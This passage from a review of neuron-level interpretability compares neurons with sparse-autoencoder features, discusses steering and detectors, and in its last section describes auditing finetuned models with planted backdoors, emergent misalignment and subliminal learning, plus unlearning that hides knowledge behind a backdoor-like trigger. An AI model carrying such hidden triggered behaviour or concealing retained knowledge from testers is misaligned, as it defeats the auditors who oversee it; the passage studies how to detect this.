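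The result gives little information about which inputs activate a neuron. A neuron that adds "John" in a hundred unrelated situations would pass this test, but we would need to know those situations to predict when it is active. The lens's limits also affect the figure, especially in the early layers, where Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that neurons are more polysemantic. Avrahamy and colleagues looked at several groups of tokens within one weight vector and found that some of the weaker groups also matched real activations. A lens reading that concentrates on the strongest tokens could miss these groups.

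### Neurons and learned features on the same tests

Even imperfect neurons might be as interpretable as the features that researchers train to replace them. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in five models using SAEBench, a set of tests designed for sparse autoencoders, with the neurons of randomly initialised MLP blocks as a baseline. The table shows results for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. The description score measures how well a language model can predict a unit's activity from a summary, and sparse probing measures how well a few units identify a concept.

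| Units | Description score | Sparse probing | Interpretable to a human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.78 | 0.85 | 15 of 50 |
| Transcoder features | 0.79 | 0.85 | 27 of 50 |
| All neurons | 0.71 | 0.83 | 14 of 50 |
| Ten strongest neurons per token | 0.77 | 0.77 | 18 of 50 |
| Neurons with random weights | 0.68 | 0.80 | Not rated |

SAEs scored slightly better than neurons on descriptions. They also did better at separating concepts that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession, although Ye and colleagues found that score very unstable. Neurons were less prone to feature absorption. Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs and transcoders offer only a limited advantage over neurons.

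On both automatic tests in the table, the trained model's neurons scored only 0.03 higher than the random baseline. Because these tests barely detect the effect of training, they are weak evidence about whether neurons or SAE features are better. Keeping only ten neurons per token raised the description score to the level of the SAE, but those ten neurons explained just 16 per cent of the variance in the block's output.

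The human ratings seem to contradict Cammarata, since the rater found 36 of 50 neurons uninterpretable. But the rater, who co-wrote the paper, saw only ten top texts per unit and no information about outputs. The procedure also used only positive activations, so it ignored one of the two poles. The same rater found 35 of 50 SAE features uninterpretable, whereas Dunefsky and colleagues had judged 38 of 50 interpretable in a different model. Such percentages depend so heavily on the rater and the material that only comparisons within one study are of much use.

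Ye and colleagues also compared the output vectors of neurons with the decoder vectors of transcoder features. They found 527 matching pairs, defined as those with a cosine above 0.9. For 41 per cent of neurons and 66 per cent of transcoder features, even the closest counterpart had a cosine below 0.3. Of 50 neurons with a match, 23 were interpretable, compared with 9 of 50 without a close counterpart. This fits the later finding that transcoders often copy neurons, and suggests that they tend to copy the more interpretable ones.

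Neurons and SAE features are also close on other tasks. Arora and colleagues needed about as many neurons as SAE features for their subject-verb circuits. Such results remove one of the main reasons for preferring learned features, though they don't show that neurons have single meanings.

### Strong activations, all activations and effects

Many of these disagreements shrink once we ask which activations each study counted. Take an invented neuron like Cammarata's Titanic example that is active on 1,000 tokens in a sample:

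| Tokens | Number | Strength of each activation | Share of activations | Share of total strength | Share of squared strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the Titanic | 50 | 10 | 5% | 34% | 84% |
| About other ships or steam engines | 300 | 1 | 30% | 21% | 5% |
| No clear pattern | 650 | 1 | 65% | 45% | 11% |

Three descriptions of this neuron are correct, depending on which activations are examined and how they are weighted. Most activations picked at random show no clear pattern. The 50 strongest all fit a single concept, the Titanic. Text about the Titanic also accounts for most of the neuron's total squared activation, a useful measure because squared activation is proportional to the squared length of what the neuron adds to the residual stream.

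The main studies differ in the same way:

| Researchers | What they asked | Activations that counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | Does a short explanation capture over half of the variance? | Five top and five random excerpts | Yes for 1.7% of neurons |
| Cammarata | Does this pole have one main job? | Mostly strong ones | Yes for about 90% of poles |
| Tigges and colleagues | Does one mode dominate? | Those with the most causal effect | Yes for most neurons |
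| Shone and Dunlap | Does the neuron add two unrelated concepts at once? | A sample, judged by output | Yes in about 1% of cases or fewer |
| inneratom-ai | How many neurons must stay on? | All, ranked by strength | 21.5 to 37.9% per token in Gemma 3 |

Measuring by effect seems the most defensible choice for explaining what a model does, because an activation that changes nothing needs no explanation. But weak activations can have a large combined effect. In the invented example, the 950 weak activations are on different tokens and have little effect. If 950 neurons were each weakly active on the same token and their output vectors pointed in similar directions, their combined output could be larger than that of a single neuron at strength 10.

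Researchers at Anthropic may have met this problem in 2022, when they designed an activation function called SoLU to make neurons easier to interpret. SoLU worsened the model's performance, but an extra normalisation step restored it. They later suspected that this step lets superposition be "smuggled through in smaller activations", as quoted in *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*. If the same happens in ordinary models, a neuron's strong activations could seem to match a single concept while its weak ones carry information missing from its description. The ablations limit how much information this can be on average text, but they can't exclude it for particular tokens.

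### Neurons as detectors

Practical tests avoid some of these questions, since they only measure whether a detector finds harmful text. They also set an easier standard, because a researcher who needs a detector can pick one good neuron from the hundreds of thousands in a model and ignore the rest.

Shone and Dunlap used neurons from open-weight models to detect harmful text, without additional training or labelled examples. They selected the neurons with either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. The neurons generally did this better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

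For a known type of harm with plenty of examples, a trained classifier remains a better choice than individual neurons. Neurons could help when nobody has collected examples yet. Even if a neuron detects a harm accurately, that is only modest evidence that it responds to a single concept, because a neuron that responds to both bomb-making and baroque music would do well on any test set that contains little baroque music.

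### Steering with single neurons

Neurons did better at steering, where they roughly matched trained vectors, as described earlier. But this result concerns only the output side, because adding a neuron's output vector by hand bypasses its reading weights. Steering therefore works equally well however many triggers the neuron has.

The *Neuron Persona Library*, a public website, covers all 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B rather than a selection. It records how the model answered "Who are you?" when each neuron was pushed up, and again when it was pushed down. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4 per cent, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. For example, it said it was a smallpox virus when one neuron in layer 7 was pushed up.

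These pushes are far stronger than what a single neuron normally adds. The first attempt adds a vector 1.25 times as long as the typical residual stream at that layer, and the makers reduce the strength only if the reply is incoherent. Hewitt showed that one vector can have different effects at different strengths, so a reply under such a push may not show what the neuron does in ordinary use. A comparison with random vectors of the same length would show how many of the personas depend on the neuron at all. The makers also acknowledge that they used a single prompt, that a language model assigned all the labels, and that some results change between runs. When they repeated 580 clear personas under three conditions, 536 reappeared.

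### Auditing finetuned models

Finetuning, which trains an existing model further on a narrower set of examples, can introduce behaviour that the model's users don't know about. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original, which is simple because finetuning leaves the number and order of the neurons unchanged. An auditor using learned features would first have to check that a dictionary trained on the original model still fits the finetuned one.

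They tested three kinds of model in which researchers had deliberately created a problem. Some had backdoors, where a particular trigger switches on a hidden behaviour. Others showed emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general. The third kind had undergone subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs seem unrelated to the trait.

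Neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours in these models, partly because finetuning reused functions the neurons already had from the original training. If finetuning had given neurons entirely new roles, descriptions made for the original model would have been useless in the finetuned one. The test cases were easier than a real audit in one respect, because each model was known to have a planted behaviour.

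The same comparison helped explain how the unlearning methods from the previous section hide knowledge without removing it. When a model also seemed to forget material beyond the training examples, the mechanism resembled a backdoor, with the hazardous topic presumably acting as the trigger that lowers accuracy. An auditor who tested such a model only by asking it questions could easily conclude that the knowledge was gone.
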